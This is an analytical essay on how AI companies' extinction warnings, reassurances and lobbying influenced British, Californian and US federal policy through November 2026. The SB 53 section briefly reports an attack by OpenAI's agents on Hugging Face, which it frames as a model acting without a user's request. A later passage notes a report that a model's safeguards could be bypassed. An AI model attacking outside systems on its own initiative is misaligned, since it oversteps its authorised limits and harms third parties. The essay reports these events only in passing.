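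That October, shortly before Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He argued that when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to act. This is very good evidence that companies' warnings drew an official's attention, because he gave them as one of his reasons. But he also published the government's own analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and the government had committed £100 million to an AI taskforce before the extinction statement appeared.

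Sunak distrusted the companies and had the government pay to find out whether their warnings were true. He said they should not be "marking their own homework" and announced an AI Safety Institute to test their models. The institute, under a slightly different name, later checked Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview.

The warnings did not persuade Sunak to regulate. He called it "a point of principle" not to rush, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also told the public that extinction was not a risk to lose sleep over "right now".

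The US Senate also heard about AI's promise and danger mainly from people in the industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines six hearings from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified for about 15 hours in all. At the first, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the qualification. Company claims could thus become stronger when lawmakers repeated them.

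Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But he dismissed some experts' call for a pause, because he saw the industry as a gold rush that nobody would stop. Large claims seem to have pushed him in opposite directions by making the danger look close and the industry look unstoppable. The study blames industry for spreading this sense of inevitability, but the most extravagant number in the hearings came from Stuart Russell, an academic who had signed the call for a pause. He estimated the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

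Congress did not pass a law on advanced models after the hearings. Fortune (2024) reported that by July 2024 it had mostly given up on acting until after that year's elections. The elections are a simpler explanation for the delay than the suspicion many people had felt about Altman's request for regulation.

### California's SB 1047

With Congress stalled, the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. These included mass casualties and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors from 2028.

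Warnings from inside the industry were prominent in the case for the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) began its analysis with an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". It also quoted the extinction statement and named the chief executives who had signed it, along with the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

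The committee also used the companies' reassurances against them, calling the bill's requirements "not onerous" partly because they broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". A company that has publicized its careful safety tests will find it hard to argue that a law requiring such tests would ruin it.

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes letters in which Google and Meta attacked the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic also sent letters.

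| Company | What its leaders had said about the danger | What it told California about the bill |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement and asked for licences | Opposed it, and wanted federal rules instead |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement | In July, would support it only with large changes; in August, thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
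| Google | Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the extinction statement | Said it would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI |
| Meta | Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, was not worried about extinction | Said it would "deter AI innovation" |

Meta's position was consistent. Leaders of the other three companies had ranked the danger of AI with that of pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies then resisted a bill about catastrophes. Resisting it wasn't necessarily hypocritical, because a person can believe in a danger and dislike a particular remedy.

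#### Anthropic's two letters

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that there was "a strong likelihood" that AI systems would soon be capable of catastrophic harm, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. But it opposed giving the state broad powers to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted companies to design and publish their own safety plans. The state would punish them for lying about a plan or failing to follow it, and could step in if a catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise, courts would hold a company liable after a disaster if a poor plan had contributed to it.

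Anthropic argued that the state might enforce the wrong precautions because nobody yet knew which ones worked. The first time Anthropic applied its own safety policy to a product, it found many ambiguities in the policy. Its argument is a good one against detailed rules, but liability is a weak deterrent for very large disasters because a company cannot lose more than it has. A company worth $20 billion that caused $100 billion in damage would pay for at most a fifth of it.

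Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments and dropped plans for a new state agency to oversee the law. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It expected serious misuse of AI in perhaps one to three years and feared Congress would not act in time.

*Artificial Guarantees*, a list of companies' inconsistent statements by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts Amodei's warning of destruction within one to three years with Anthropic's lobbying against enforcement in California. The comparison fairly represents Anthropic's July letter but omits its August letter.

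#### OpenAI's letter and its allies in Congress

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle threats such as biological weapons and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California, but it did not deny the danger. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Congress was not expected to act soon, so OpenAI's preference for federal rules would in practice have delayed regulation.

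Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, did question the danger. In her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she complained that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored proven harms such as discrimination and misinformation. She cited academic research and a federal report on open models, and did not accuse companies of exaggerating for profit.

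Lofgren also feared that companies would leave California or withhold their models there, citing Meta's recent decision to keep a model out of Europe because of the rules there. OpenAI then quoted her fear in its own letter, so a concern she had supported with one company's decision became evidence for another company. Wiener pointed out that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had also predicted that everyone would leave, and nobody had.

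#### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting (Newsom, 2024). He also disagreed with the view that the state had no role in regulating threats to national security, which had been OpenAI's main argument.

He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also hold large models to strict standards even when they performed basic tasks. He wanted rules that took account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, much as OpenAI had asked the European Union to do in 2022.

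Newsom's point about false security better supports widening the bill than vetoing it, because the veto left every model outside the bill's rules. Like the companies, he also worried about curtailing innovation, and he began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He did not mention executives' warnings or accuse executives of raising false alarms. He preferred evidence from government experts, much of whose work was still under way.

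In the month before the veto, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI. Fear of extinction had evidently not distracted California's legislators from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites suggestive evidence that policymakers elsewhere also kept or increased their attention to immediate harms as talk of extinction spread.

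#### What the delay changed

California passed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener, in September 2025, and Anthropic had already endorsed it. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In July 2024, Anthropic had asked for 15 days, which is the deadline in SB 53.

The definition of an incident also changed. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 included cases in which a model raised the risk of a catastrophe by acting without a user's request. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require a report. Reporting the attack to the state would not have stopped it, and OpenAI disclosed it anyway, but another company might not disclose a similar attack unless required to.

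Companies helped to delay California's rules by a year and to narrow them, mostly by arguing about cost, jurisdiction and how immature the science was. They seldom told the state that their models were safe, so SB 1047 is better evidence of the power of lobbying than of reassurance.

### GPT-5 and the "Doomer narratives"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users were disappointed. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that a backlash against the model's colder personality forced the company to bring back its predecessor, GPT-4o.

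Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argues that OpenAI had taught people to expect a much larger and more capable model with each new GPT number. GPT-5 was not much bigger than its predecessors, and the length of the tasks it could complete fit the existing trend. But observers who had expected a leap concluded that progress was slowing. The article warns that policymakers might then see less need to prepare for powerful AI. If they did, the inflated product name would have made AI safety seem less urgent even though progress had not slowed.

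Two days after the launch, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He said people who feared AI had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave all others behind. Instead, he argued, the leading models performed similarly, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different skills. He also said predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI itself.

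Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead, and competition at the top was still close in late 2026. But this was weak evidence against a take-off, because the companies would also be close together before a take-off began. It was no evidence against dangers that do not depend on one company winning, such as cyberattacks. Five companies with similar models might even be less careful than one company with a secure lead. Sacks did allow that the race "could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

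In the post, an official used an unimpressive period for AI as an argument against worrying, but that doesn't show that GPT-5 changed his mind. The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation from the start. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day back in office, nearly seven months before GPT-5. Despite the disappointment, California's legislators passed SB 53 the month after GPT-5's release.

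### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". 404 Media reports that he wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. On 14 October Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

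Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that a week later Amodei rebutted the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

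Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 are a better test of Sacks's charge than either side's statements, and they partly support it. Anthropic favoured rules modelled on its own safety policy, which it said was a reasonable burden for a company of its size, and it opposed stricter ones. But it also praised the bill for largely exempting smaller companies, and its amendments would have made the law less demanding for everyone. A company that wanted to crush start-ups would have asked for a lower threshold than $100 million. Start-ups could still suffer indirectly if the law discouraged larger companies from giving their models away, as Lofgren and Meta feared.

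Sacks's attack is the clearest case of an official using distrust of a company to dismiss its warnings. But distrust was probably not the source of his opinion, because in August he had rejected the same fears on grounds that had nothing to do with anyone's motives. If his main objection had been a financial interest, he should have taken the warnings more seriously when they came from academics with nothing to sell. He went on attacking pessimism in general, and Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 he was warning it could make America lose the AI race.

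Distrust of AI companies could also push officials towards regulation. Sunak set up a testing institute because he did not want companies to grade themselves, and California's legislators strengthened protections for whistleblowers after employees complained that AI companies had silenced them. In both cases, distrust seems to have strengthened the policy that officials already favoured.

### The federal government restricts new models

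In June 2026, the Trump administration began to exercise the kind of control that Sacks, eight months earlier, had accused Anthropic of seeking. Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. It set up a clearing house for information about software flaws and a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. A leaked earlier draft, which Trump had declined to sign, would have allowed 90 days.

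The order came two months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its ability to find software flaws, and the order addressed the same danger. The timing suggests Anthropic's warning had some influence. But the UK's AI Security Institute had also confirmed much of what Anthropic said about Mythos, so officials had reason to be concerned even if they didn't trust the company.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5, which had just come out. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

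The trigger was apparently a report from Amazon, an Anthropic investor, that someone could get past the model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the decision as arbitrary, because the government had no formal test or agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous. It also says it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Both motives are plausible. Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February, after the dispute over surveillance and weapons.

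Either way, the episode fits poorly with the theory that AI companies warn about their models to help sell them, because a company that says its models are dangerous gives the government grounds for taking them off the market. OpenAI soon faced pressure too. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

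None of this was formally a licensing system. Just Security pointed out that the order disclaimed any mandatory approval process, and that the administration could not lawfully create one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. But a company that has just seen the government remove a competitor's product will be reluctant to refuse a voluntary review. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached similar conclusions.

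The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and was still refusing to release information about it in November, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models it covers, what evidence officials rely on, or how far companies' claims about their own models determine which ones the government restricts. Tech Policy Press argued that any threshold, public or classified, should only decide which models get a closer look. Officials would then need to test those models for dangerous abilities and watch for changes made after their initial training.

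The federal reversal is good evidence for the rival explanation. The main change was that models had become much better at hacking. The same president was in office, and his officials had no new reason to trust AI companies. The companies' warnings may have directed officials' attention to this risk, but the models' abilities probably mattered more.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

Trump's public statements did not match his administration's actions. On 14 September 2026, less than a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three months earlier, his administration had forced two models off the market. The word "hoax" suggests that someone is deceiving the public, which is consistent with distrust of the people giving the warnings.

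On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

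This was a real change in tone, but a smaller change in policy. He cited competition with China as his reason for limiting guardrails, and in the reported remarks he did not credit AI companies with changing his mind. The September warnings had also made AI a leading news story, most voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI, and the midterm elections took place on 3 November. With so many possible causes in seven weeks, nobody can say with confidence which one moved him.

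Other officials reacted more directly to events. California's lawsuit against OpenAI arose from the attack on Hugging Face, and the Federal Trade Commission asked companies for documents about safety incidents. Both also examined what companies had promised about their safeguards. Once an incident had given officials a reason to investigate, the companies' earlier reassurances gave them material to examine instead of delaying action. This probably happens only after a visible failure.

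### The superintelligence ban and the midterm elections

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would apply to systems already in use.

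Sanders's interest in AI did not depend on the September warnings. In October 2025, as Chueri and Törnberg note, he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, and a few months later he proposed a moratorium on new data centres. Forecasting losses on that scale means taking seriously what companies tell employers about replacing staff. Sales claims can therefore make a politician more eager to regulate, even if he does not trust the people making them.

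In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. Amodei had put the same danger first in his September essay, though he wanted a joint slowdown by companies rather than a ban. Researchers had worried about self-improving AI for decades, so the idea may not have come from Anthropic. But legislators can now cite Amodei, the head of a leading company, as saying that self-improvement is happening, even when they support a remedy he did not propose.

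Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Voters can see most of these harms without a warning from an executive. They also sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local measures on the subject.

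According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If so, the election will change AI policy mainly as a side effect of voters' other concerns. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas that could force companies to produce internal records they have never shown outsiders. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely, but any bill would still need Trump's signature.
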